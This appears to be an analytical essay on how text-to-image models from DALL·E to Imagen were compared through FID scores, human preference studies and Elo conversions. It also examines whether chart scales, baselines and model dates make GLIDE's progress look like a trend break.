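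Selection among 512 candidates per caption helped DALL·E somewhat. In one of the GLIDE paper's tests, selection raised DALL·E's share of the caption votes from 17 to 29 per cent, but its share of the realism votes only from 9 to 11 per cent. So selection probably explains part of DALL·E's win on captions and little of its win on realism.

Another GAN did even worse relative to its FID. XMC-GAN, which trained on COCO, had an FID of 9.33, better than GLIDE's or DALL·E 2's. *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) compared its images for 1,000 COCO captions with those of Parti, a Google transformer that had not trained on COCO. Judges preferred Parti 91.7 per cent of the time for realism and 90.5 per cent for matching the caption. Parti isn't a diffusion model, so this doesn't show how XMC-GAN would have done against GLIDE. But the result makes it hard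 to believe that XMC-GAN's pictures were as good as its FID implies.

### How much of GLIDE's lead was sharpness

Nichol and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons for each question. If a judge said that neither picture was significantly better, each model received half a win. The team ran the test under several conditions. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting for DALL·E's transformer, makes the model choose more likely codes.

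| Condition | GLIDE's realism wins, temperature 1 | at 0.85 | GLIDE's caption wins, temperature 1 | at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 91% | 84% | 83% | 80% |
| Selection for DALL·E only | 89% | 87% | 71% | 69% |
| Selection for DALL·E, GLIDE blurred | 72% | 66% | 63% | 61% |

For the last row, the team passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL·E's compression, which blurs them. That cut GLIDE's realism win rate from 87 to 66 per cent at the lower temperature, removing more than half of its lead over 50 per cent. Much of what the judges liked about GLIDE was therefore detail that DALL·E's compression removes. FID is also sensitive to that detail, which may be one reason it matches the judges' preference here.

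Blurring also lowered GLIDE's score on the caption question by 8 points, even though a blurred picture shows the same objects in the same places. Judges seem to let the look of a picture influence their answer about its content. The DALL·E workers answered both questions on one page, so the two results may not be independent. *Imagen 3* (2024), a paper on a later Google model, evaluated each aspect separately to avoid this.

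### More variety in DALL·E 2

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) compared DALL·E 2 with GLIDE in much the same way and added a question about variety. For that question, judges saw two grids of 16 pictures, each made from a single COCO caption, and chose the more diverse one. All three questions had a "Not sure" option.

| Question | DALL·E 2's win rate | 95% margin of error |
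|---|---|---|
| More realistic | 48.9% | ±3.1 |
| Better match with the caption | 45.3% | ±3.0 |
| More varied | 70.5% | ±2.8 |

Judges could not clearly separate GLIDE and DALL·E 2 on realism. GLIDE matched captions slightly better, and the paper reports that DALL·E 2 more often mixed up which object should have which colour. DALL·E 2's clear advantage was variety, which people could see only when they looked at many pictures for the same prompt. The 15 per cent improvement in FID reflected this gain in variety, not better pictures or closer matches to the prompt.

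Guidance accounts for some of the difference in variety. As the guidance scale rises, GLIDE's pictures for a prompt converge on the same camera angle, colours and sizes. DALL·E 2 first chooses a CLIP description of the picture and then draws it, so guiding only the drawing stage does not change the description. When the team lowered GLIDE's guidance scale to 2, its pictures came very close to DALL·E 2's in realism and in how well they matched the captions, but they were still less varied.

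This near tie is surprising given how much attention DALL·E 2 received, but most people could not compare it with the full GLIDE. They had only the small public version, which judges in a study by Galatolo and colleagues found clearly less convincing than DALL·E 2. People also used a production version of DALL·E 2, which OpenAI had trained for longer than the tested model and on a larger dataset filtered for attractive pictures. The showcase pictures at the front of the DALL·E 2 paper come from this production version.

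### Imagen and harder prompts

In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested Imagen on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counting, misspelled words and conflicting scenes such as "A horse riding an astronaut." For each prompt, judges saw eight random pictures from each model. They chose which set was of higher quality and which better represented the caption, or said they had no preference. Each category had 25 judges, 275 in all, and the team did not screen out unreliable ones.

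Judges preferred Imagen to the public version of DALL·E 2 for image quality in every category, and clearly preferred it for matching the caption in seven. The paper shows the size of the overall lead only as bars in a chart, but its direction matches the 30 per cent fall in FID, where lower is better.

Human judges and automatic metrics disagreed in an experiment by the Imagen team. Imagen processes the prompt with T5-XXL, a language network trained only on text. The team trained one version of the image model with T5-XXL and another with CLIP's text network. The two versions had about the same FID and CLIP score on COCO, but on DrawBench judges preferred the T5-XXL version's pictures for their match with the text in all 11 categories.

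COCO's easy captions probably contributed to this as much as FID did. When people rated how accurately COCO captions described the pictures, Imagen's images scored 91.4 out of 100 and the original photographs scored 91.9. Even with human judges, a better text network had very little room to raise the score.

The paper also lists an FID of 17.89 for DALL·E, while the GLIDE paper gives about 28. With the lower figure, the fall in FID from DALL·E to GLIDE is 32 per cent instead of 56. The choice of figure therefore changes the size of the break on an FID chart, but it doesn't affect the judges' verdict on GLIDE.

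### From a win rate to a distance

Win rates from separate tests can't be added directly. If B beats A in 90 per cent of comparisons and C beats B in 90 per cent, C obviously can't beat A in 180 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model solves this by giving every model a strength s, such that

P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A win rate of 90 per cent means the winner is nine times as strong as the loser. If C is nine times as strong as B, and B is nine times as strong as A, then C is 81 times as strong as A and should beat A in 81 of 82 comparisons, or 98.8 per cent.

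The Elo scale, which comes from chess, uses logarithms to turn these ratios into differences that can be added. For a win rate p, the difference in rating is

D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A win rate of 50 per cent corresponds to a rating difference of zero, 75 per cent to 191 points, and 90 per cent to 382. If one generator beats a second 90 per cent of the time, and the second beats a third at the same rate, the first and third are 763 points apart. The scale has no natural zero, so a rating is meaningful only in comparison with another.

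With more than two models, researchers look for the set of ratings that makes all the observed results most likely. Nichol and colleagues did this for a large and a small GLIDE, with and without guidance. (The formula in their paper has the two ratings the wrong way round in the exponent, but this is presumably a misprint, because the results are the right way up.)

| Parameters | Guidance scale | Realism rating | Caption rating |
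|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 1 (no guidance) | −131.8 | −136.4 |
| 0.3 billion | 4 | 28.2 | 70.9 |
| 3.5 billion | 1 (no guidance) | −23.9 | −27.1 |
| 3.5 billion | 3 | 133.0 | 140.5 |

Guidance raised the large model's realism rating by 157 points, equivalent to a win rate of 71 per cent over the same model without it. Making the model nearly 12 times as large added only 105 to 108 points, and the small model with guidance outranked the large one without it. Human ratings therefore depend on sampling settings too. GLIDE's best FID came at a guidance scale of 1.5, but the team used a scale of 3 when human judges compared types of guidance. The FID of 12.24 and the 87 per cent win rate may therefore have been measured on rather different images from the same model.

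### A majority of five is not one judge

The 90 per cent for DALL·E and the 87 per cent for GLIDE come from different voting rules, so their closeness doesn't show that the two steps were about the same size. DALL·E's figure is the share of pairs in which at least three of five workers chose it. A majority vote exaggerates a preference because it removes most of the disagreement among the judges.

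Suppose each of five judges independently picks the new model with probability q. It wins the vote if three, four or five of them pick it, which happens with probability

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

For q = 0.75, the three terms are 0.264, 0.396 and 0.237, which add up to 0.90. A 90 per cent majority result can therefore come from judges who each pick the new model three times in four. A 75 per cent preference rate corresponds to a difference of about 190 Elo points, half of the 382 that the formula gives for 90 per cent.

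The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge. At the other extreme, if all five judges agreed on every pair, each would pick DALL·E 90 per cent of the time. The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, suppose each judge picks DALL·E with a probability of 95 per cent in 70 of 100 pairs and 60 per cent in the other 30. DALL·E would again win about 90 of the 100 majority votes, but the average judge would pick it 84.5 per cent of the time, which gives a difference of 295 points.

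Ties affect GLIDE's figure in the opposite direction. If judges preferred GLIDE in 80 per cent of comparisons, DALL·E in 6 per cent and neither in 14 per cent, GLIDE's win rate would be 87 per cent with each tie counted as half a win, and 93 per cent with ties excluded.

Converted to Elo points, with the ties left as they are, the published results become:

| Step | Realism | Match with the caption |
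|---|---|---|
| DF-GAN to DALL·E | 190 to 380 | 230 to 460 |
| DALL·E to GLIDE | 330 | 139 |
| GLIDE to DALL·E 2 | −8 | −33 |

On realism, GLIDE's improvement over DALL·E may well have been larger than DALL·E's over DF-GAN, despite GLIDE's lower win rate. On matching the caption, DALL·E's improvement was larger even at the low end of its range, and it came before OpenAI used diffusion for text-to-image work. But part of that improvement came from picking the best of many candidate images. Without selection, GLIDE's caption lead over DALL·E grows to between 241 and 275 points, and DALL·E's lead over DF-GAN would presumably shrink. The credit each model deserves therefore depends on whether selection counts as part of DALL·E.

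### Adding the steps together

The differences in the realism column add up to between 510 and 700 points from DF-GAN to DALL·E 2. If the Bradley–Terry model held, judges would prefer DALL·E 2 to DF-GAN in 95 to 98 per cent of comparisons. This is plausible, but none of these papers tested it, and there are good reasons not to rely heavily on the total.

The same name can refer to different models. OpenAI compared its research version of DALL·E 2 with GLIDE, while Google compared Imagen with the public version of DALL·E 2. Combining the two results to rank Imagen against GLIDE treats both versions as one model. The studies also differed in how many pictures judges saw at once and in their prompts, which came from COCO captions in OpenAI's study and DrawBench in Google's.

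Bradley–Terry also assumes that each model has a single strength against all opponents. But people may judge one pair by its objects and another by its sharpness, as GLIDE's blurred pictures suggest, and then the differences between models need not add up. Imagen's developers compared it with both GLIDE and DALL·E 2, which allows a rough check. Judges favoured Imagen over GLIDE on quality in 10 of 11 categories and on the caption in 8. They favoured it over DALL·E 2 on quality in all 11 and on the caption in 7. GLIDE and DALL·E 2 thus did about equally well against Imagen, as expected from their near tie with each other. The counts are too coarse to test whether larger differences add up.

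All four comparisons also come from the developers of the new model, who chose the prompts, the settings and the competing model. They don't seem to have made these choices just to win, since OpenAI published DALL·E 2's slight losses to GLIDE. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because they had no access to the models. When Ding and colleagues asked people to compare CogView with three GANs on 50 COCO captions, they had to leave out the unreleased DALL·E. *Make-A-Scene* (2022) instead used a reimplementation of DALL·E with 4 billion parameters, a third of the original's 12 billion.

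The results in *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) show how much substituting one model for another can affect a comparison. The VQGAN-CLIP method steers an image generator with CLIP and needs far fewer parameters than DALL·E or GLIDE. Its developers asked for access to both models and were refused, so they compared it with the small public version of GLIDE and minDALL-E instead. People rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5.

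| Model | Average rating |
|---|---|
| GLIDE (public version), classifier-free guidance | 2.3 |
| minDALL-E | 2.7 |
| GLIDE (public version), CLIP guidance | 3.3 |

The team's own method came out ahead of all three. The public GLIDE with classifier-free guidance, the type OpenAI preferred, scored below the small imitation of DALL·E, whereas OpenAI had found that the full GLIDE beat the full DALL·E. It also scored below the public GLIDE with the other type of guidance, although OpenAI's judges had rated classifier-free guidance 82 Elo points higher for matching the caption. Differences in the models probably explain much of this. But the test used only 12 prompts, chosen by developers who knew how such models behave, so that choice may also have contributed.

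### Many models under one protocol

Testing all models under a single protocol avoids the problems of chaining, but such tests were rare in 2021 and 2022. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 text-to-image papers, including those on DALL·E, CogView and Parti. Many relied only on automatic measures such as FID, and others described their human tests too poorly for anyone to repeat them.

Their own protocol uses a fixed scale, so a model's score doesn't depend on which other models it is compared with. Ratings of real photographs give the scale a meaningful upper end. This protocol produced the realism ratings that disagreed with FID on COCO captions. They concluded from the four models they tested that automatic measures, including CLIP score, don't match human perception.

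*ImageReward* (2023) supports that conclusion with a comparison of six models. Neither zero-shot FID nor CLIP score followed the human ranking, but the ImageReward network did. However, the judges were the researchers who had built the network. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) adds that such networks had been trained only on pictures from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so nobody had checked whether they could score pictures from other models.

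The number of papers that say FID disagrees with people overstates the evidence. *Human Preference Score v2* bases this claim on earlier preference studies, including one by Wu and colleagues. That study introduced the first Human Preference Score but tested FID only on pictures by the same model. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) cites Otani and colleagues, among others. Neither passage reports a new test of FID.

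HEIM, described in *Holistic Evaluation of Text-To-Image Models* (2023), was probably the largest effort of the period to evaluate many models with one procedure. It covers 26 models and 12 aspects of image generation, including fit with the prompt, originality, bias and toxicity. Human judges rate how well an image fits its prompt and how attractive it is, both from 1 to 5, and say whether its subject is clear. HEIM also computes FID and CLIP score for the same models. The separate human ratings can show that a model's images became more attractive without fitting their prompts any better, which a single vote for the preferred image would hide.

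### Ratings against current rivals

Public image arenas collect preferences continuously. Visitors see two pictures for the same prompt, usually without the models' names, and vote for one. The site then fits Elo or Bradley–Terry ratings to all the votes. Koo and colleagues took their human ratings of models up to 2025 from one such public leaderboard. Arenas fix several faults of the older comparisons, since the developers don't run the vote and each new model is compared with many others. Where visitors write their own prompts, as in Kirstain and colleagues' web app, the prompts are also closer to ordinary use than COCO captions are.

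An arena is good at ranking the models available at one time, but its ratings are a poor record of progress over the years because they depend on the other models in the pool. In an invented example, a site keeps the average rating at 1,000, and each new model beats the previous best in 75 per cent of votes, a lead of about 190 points. Model B leaves the pool after the second year.

| Year | Model B | Model A | Model C | Model D |
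|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 905 | 1,095 | | |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,190 | |
| 3 | | 810 | 1,000 | 1,190 |

Model A loses 285 points although its pictures never change. In the third year, the new leader beats the old one by as much as before, but the top rating stays at 1,190, which looks like a plateau. A site can prevent this by fixing the rating of one old model. The ratings of new models then rise, but they depend on a long chain of comparisons, each of which adds uncertainty.

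As in the Muse comparison, even a well-anchored rating measures how consistently people prefer one picture, not how much better it is. Voters also start to choose mostly by style once most models draw simple prompts correctly. A model can then gain 100 points by making prettier pictures, while the same gain a few years earlier might have meant that it had learned to draw hands.

Real photographs are a steadier basis for comparison than other models, because they don't improve. The Imagen team used 200 captioned photographs from COCO and asked which looked more real, the photograph or Imagen's picture for the same caption. About 73 people judged each pair, and the team kept only those who had answered at least 80 per cent of the control questions correctly. These judges chose Imagen's picture 39.5 per cent of the time, which puts it 74 Elo points behind the photographs. Without the captions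 that mentioned people, the figure rose to 43.9 per cent, or 43 points behind. If developers had repeated this test for every new model since 2021, with the same photographs and instructions, they would have a far better record of progress in realism than either FID or arena ratings provide. Scenes such as a horse riding an astronaut have no photograph to compare with, so the test would still leave out a large part of what these models do.

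## How scale, baseline and dates decide whether a chart shows a break

Two people can use the same published COCO scores and still disagree about whether progress broke from its trend in 2021 or 2022. Their conclusions depend on how they scale the axis, which earlier models they use as a baseline and what date they give each model. To compare the effects of these choices, they need a fixed way to measure a break.

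### Turning a step into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes one. AI Impacts is a research project that looks for abrupt advances in the history of technology. It measures a step by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate:

1. List the best known result at each date.
2. Choose a stretch of the earlier trend, either linear or exponential, and calculate its average rate from the first and last points.
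3. Divide the new step by that rate to get years of progress.
4. Subtract the years that actually passed.

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At that rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. Only five years have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a step of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

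The method needs at least two earlier data points. AI Impacts calls a step "robust" only if a researcher also judges that it clearly departs from an established trend. A step can equal decades of progress at the earlier rate and still fail this test if the earlier results are few or erratic.

XMC-GAN made the biggest step among the models trained on COCO. From AttnGAN in November 2017 to DF-GAN in August 2020, FID fell from 35.49 to 21.42, or about 5.1 points a year. XMC-GAN followed five months later with 9.33. At the earlier rate, that 12.09-point gain would have taken 2.4 years, so XMC-GAN was 1.9 years ahead of the trend. It cut the best score by more than half but was still far below the 10-year threshold, because the earlier models had also improved quickly.

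### Points, square roots and logarithms

Papers print plain FID, and most charts use it. FID is a squared distance, so it also makes sense to plot its square root, which is the distance itself. A logarithmic scale has the advantage of making every halving of the score look equally large. None of the three can be called the correct scale, because nobody has shown that equal steps on any of them correspond to equal improvements in the pictures.

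The choice changes XMC-GAN's lead over the trend. The last column replaces the published scores of AttnGAN and DF-GAN with the approximate ones from the DALL·E team's chart, 35.2 and 26.5 respectively.

| Scale | Lead with published GAN scores | Lead with the DALL·E team's GAN scores |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 1.9 years | 5.0 years |
| Square root of FID | 2.8 years | 6.9 years |
| Logarithm of FID | 4.1 years | 9.7 years |

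The same model with the same score is between 1.9 and 9.7 years ahead of the trend, and the highest value almost counts as a substantial discontinuity. AI Impacts leans towards exponential trends in ambiguous cases, which favours the bottom row. The last column is less reliable because the DALL·E team didn't measure XMC-GAN, so XMC-GAN's score comes from a different procedure.

For the zero-shot models, the papers themselves give FIDs of 12.24 for GLIDE (Nichol and colleagues), 10.39 for DALL·E 2 (Ramesh and colleagues) and 7.27 for Imagen (Saharia and colleagues). All three teams used low guidance scales for these scores, between 1.25 and 1.5. If DALL·E starts the series at 28, the total fall divides among the three steps like this:

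| Step | FID | Square root | Logarithm | Logarithm of the distance above 2.47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E to GLIDE | 76% | 69% | 61% | 57% |
| GLIDE to DALL·E 2 | 9% | 11% | 12% | 13% |
| DALL·E 2 to Imagen | 15% | 20% | 26% | 30% |

Even real photographs don't score zero, and the last column allows for this. *Make-A-Scene* reports an FID of 2.47 between COCO's training and validation photographs and treats it as a loose practical limit.

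GLIDE's step is the largest on every scale, but Imagen's is only a fifth as large in plain FID and more than half as large in the last column. A linear chart therefore shows one steep drop followed by a gradual decline, while a logarithmic chart shows two clear drops with a smaller one between them.

### Four scores for DALL·E

The size of GLIDE's step also depends on DALL·E's score, for which published sources give different values. DALL·E's own paper shows its COCO results only as curves in a chart. The GLIDE and DALL·E 2 papers both list "about 28". This figure is the best sourced, because Aditya Ramesh, DALL·E's lead developer, co-wrote all three papers and the teams worked at the company that owned the model. It is also close to the 27.5 that another team read off the chart.

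*Make-A-Scene* lists an FID of 34.60 for DALL·E. The score apparently belongs to a smaller version of DALL·E that Make-A-Scene's developers trained for their human comparison. They also didn't select the best of several candidate images, which would make the score worse than OpenAI's.

The Imagen paper lists an FID of 17.89 for DALL·E and credits it to the DALL·E paper. Google Research repeats the figure on Imagen's project page. The drop from DALL·E to GLIDE is 5.65 points if the starting score is 17.89, but nearly 16 if it is 28.

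The score of 17.89 is hard to reconcile with DALL·E's own paper, where the model did no better than DM-GAN and DF-GAN, which scored about 26.5. A score of 17.89 would have beaten them by almost 9 points, and it would have beaten even DF-GAN's published 21.42 by 3.5.

The Imagen paper's FID of 17.89 for DALL·E may be an Inception Score copied from the wrong column. HyperAI's leaderboard *Text To Image Generation On Coco* gives DALL·E an FID of 27.5 and an Inception Score of 17.9, which is 17.89 rounded to one decimal. The Imagen paper also gives GLIDE's FID as 12.4 in the introduction but 12.24 in the table. However, the leaderboard's values match readings from a chart, and nobody copying those readings would have added a second decimal. The extra digit suggests a more precise source, perhaps the original data or a separate measurement. The papers therefore don't establish a transcription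 error, but 17.89 is too doubtful to use as a baseline.

Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, still lists both 27.5 and 17.89 as FIDs for the same paper by Ramesh and colleagues, under two slightly different names for the COCO validation set.

#### GLIDE's lead in years

The zero-shot series has exactly two points before GLIDE, the minimum that AI Impacts requires: DALL·E in February 2021 and LAFITE, at 26.94, in November. GLIDE came a month after LAFITE and improved on it by 14.70 points. The number of years this represents depends almost entirely on DALL·E's score:

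| DALL·E's FID | Earlier rate, in points a year | GLIDE's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 34.60 | 10.2 | 1.4 years |
| 28 | 1.4 | 10.3 years |
| 27.5 | 0.7 | 19.6 years |
| 17.89 | none | can't be calculated |

A higher (worse) FID for DALL·E makes the drop to GLIDE larger in points. It also makes progress from DALL·E to LAFITE look faster, so the drop to GLIDE equals fewer years of progress at that earlier rate. If DALL·E's FID is instead 17.89, LAFITE scores worse than DALL·E, and there is no earlier progress to extrapolate.

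DALL·E's score of "about 28" could be anything from 27.5 to 28.5, and over that range GLIDE's lead falls from 19.6 years to 7.0. GLIDE may therefore pass the 10-year threshold, but the result isn't robust, because it rests on only two earlier points nine months apart. The later models were close to the average rate of progress since DALL·E. If DALL·E's score is taken as 28, DALL·E 2 was about three months behind that trend and Imagen about six weeks ahead.

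The doubtful figure can even reverse which step looks larger. Starting from 17.89, GLIDE reduced the distance above the 2.47 limit by 37 per cent, and Imagen later reduced it by 39 per cent, starting from 10.39. Imagen's project page also leaves out LAFITE's zero-shot score, so it lists 17.89, 12.24, 10.39 and 7.27, which looks like fairly steady progress.

#### Guided and unguided baselines

GLIDE used guidance and DALL·E did not, so the difference in their FID does not isolate the effect of diffusion. Make-A-Scene suggests how much guidance alone could matter. It is a transformer without diffusion, like DALL·E, and adding guidance lowered its FID from 14.45 to 7.55 when it was trained on COCO. That 48 per cent fall is not far from the 56 per cent fall between DALL·E and GLIDE.

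The same transformer scored 11.84 when trained without COCO's training set, slightly better than GLIDE had scored three months earlier. If DALL·E had used guidance, GLIDE's improvement over it might have been much smaller. We don't know how much guidance would have changed DALL·E's score, because the two transformers also differ in other ways.

### Models trained on COCO and zero-shot models

A longer chart has to include the COCO-trained models, but joining them to the zero-shot models in a single line is misleading. XMC-GAN sets the record in January 2021 with an FID of 9.33, followed by LAFITE (8.12), Make-A-Scene (7.55) and Imagen (7.27). DALL·E, GLIDE and DALL·E 2 never hold the record. On this chart, rapid progress ends with XMC-GAN, and FID then falls by only about 2 points in 16 months.

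But the models on this line were doing different tasks. Imagen scored slightly better than any of the COCO-trained models without using COCO's training set, and it could also draw scenes that COCO doesn't contain. COCO FID doesn't measure whether a model can draw something like the tapir made of accordion in DALL·E's paper, so the joined line hides this gain in generality.

The gap between the two lines reveals some of it:

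| Date | Best COCO-trained score | Best zero-shot score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 9.33 (XMC-GAN) | about 28 (DALL·E) | 19 |
| November 2021 | 8.12 (LAFITE) | 26.94 (LAFITE) | 18.8 |
| December 2021 | 8.12 (LAFITE) | 12.24 (GLIDE) | 4.1 |
| April 2022 | 7.55 (Make-A-Scene) | 10.39 (DALL·E 2) | 2.8 |
| May 2022 | 7.55 (Make-A-Scene) | 7.27 (Imagen) | −0.3 |

For most of 2021, models not trained on COCO had FID scores about 19 points worse than models trained on it. The gap then fell to 4 points with GLIDE and disappeared with Imagen. Plotting this gap gives the strongest case for a break of any way to plot these scores. However, the plot has only two data points before GLIDE, and the gap narrowed partly because the COCO-trained models had little room left to improve.

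No fixed correction can turn a COCO-trained score into a zero-shot one. LAFITE's FID is 18.8 points worse without COCO training, while Make-A-Scene's is only 4.3 points worse. The amount of other training data probably explains some of this difference. For the zero-shot scores, LAFITE was trained on CC3M, which has about 3 million captioned web pictures, and Make-A-Scene on 35 million image-text pairs. *LAFITE* (2021) stresses how small CC3M is next to DALL·E's 250 million pairs.

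"Zero-shot" is also a matter of degree. DALL·E's training data included some of COCO's photographs, as well as CC3M, which its developers describe as an extension of COCO. Even the zero-shot line therefore reflects both progress in methods and differences in how closely the training data resembled the test data.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Charts of composition tests raise another problem of scale, because many of these tests fail a picture for a single mistake. Suppose a prompt has four details and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it gets all four right is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. If its success rate on each detail rises to 90 per cent, that probability rises to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. An increase of half in the success rate on each detail therefore makes the success rate on the whole prompt about five times as large.

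| Year | One detail | All four details | All ten details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 |

The score for one detail rises in a straight line. With ten details, the model seems unable to do the task for two years and then improves quickly. By AI Impacts' calculation with a linear trend, the fourth year's result is exactly on trend for one detail, 0.8 years ahead for four and 3.8 years ahead for ten.

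On a logarithmic scale, both series have the same shape and neither accelerates, because the logarithm of p⁴ is four times the logarithm of p.

The assumption that errors are independent is a strong one, but it fits at least one result reasonably well. On GenEval 2, Qwen-Image gets 85.3 per cent of single elements right. If the prompts were spread evenly over lengths of three to ten elements, independent errors would leave about 38 per cent of its pictures fully correct, close to the 35.8 per cent that people found.

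#### Are such jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jump often comes from the scoring. When they scored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the share of exactly correct answers, the scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply with model size. When they measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, the scores improved smoothly.

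They also created a jump on purpose, using networks that compress small photographs and restore them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs restored with an error below a fixed limit, the score stayed low and then rose abruptly.

One reply is that people often need an all-or-nothing result. Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer is of little use. Similarly, a shopkeeper needs every letter on a sign to be right. A generator that gets each letter right 90 per cent of the time spells an eight-letter name correctly in 43 per cent of its pictures. At 99 per cent per letter, it succeeds in 92 per cent.

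Other evidence suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until the model's training error fell below a threshold. This happened even with scores that give partial credit.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest as a warning about causes. A jump in the share of fully correct pictures can be a real jump in usefulness, but it isn't evidence that the model's underlying skill improved unusually fast. Plotting the success rate for single details alongside the rate for whole prompts would show which of the two changed.

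### Training, paper or release

A model has at least three possible dates: the end of its training, the publication of its paper and its release to the public. Developers rarely announce when training ended, so charts usually use the paper's publication date. Similarly, when AI Impacts knows only that an advance happened within some period, it records the advance at the end of that period.

Small changes in date matter when the series is short. If DALL·E is dated from its unveiling in January 2021 instead of its paper in February, the gap to LAFITE grows from nine months to ten. This lowers the earlier rate of progress and raises GLIDE's lead from 10.3 to 11.5 years.

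Grouping models by calendar year has a much larger effect. The GLIDE paper appeared on 20 December 2021, so its zero-shot FID of 12.24 is the best for 2021, and a chart of each year's best score leaves out DALL·E and LAFITE. That chart shows FID falling by 5 points from 2021 to 2022. If the paper had appeared two weeks later, LAFITE's 26.94 would have been the best score for 2021, and the chart would show a fall of almost 20 points in 2022.

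Plotting models by release date can also move the break, because it leaves out models the public never got to use. OpenAI released only a small version of GLIDE, trained without pictures of people to make misuse harder, so the larger version, with an FID of 12.24, has to be left off the chart. If LAFITE is the last point before DALL·E 2, the entire fall from 26.94 to 10.39 happens in April 2022, when OpenAI began giving people access to DALL·E 2 through a preview.

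Even that would combine the research version's score with the production version's date. Release dates suit a chart of what people could do with image generators, but they are a poor choice for charting what researchers had achieved, because a company can hold a model back for reasons unrelated to its quality.

A model's published FID and its release date can refer to different versions of the model. *CoRe* reports that the published FID of MiniT2I, a small text-to-image model from 2026, belongs to a checkpoint saved before the final fine-tuning. *CoRe* measured both versions the same way on COCO, and the FID was 15.54 for that checkpoint and 27.35 for the released model. A chart that plots the published FID at the release date would attribute the earlier checkpoint's score to the released model.
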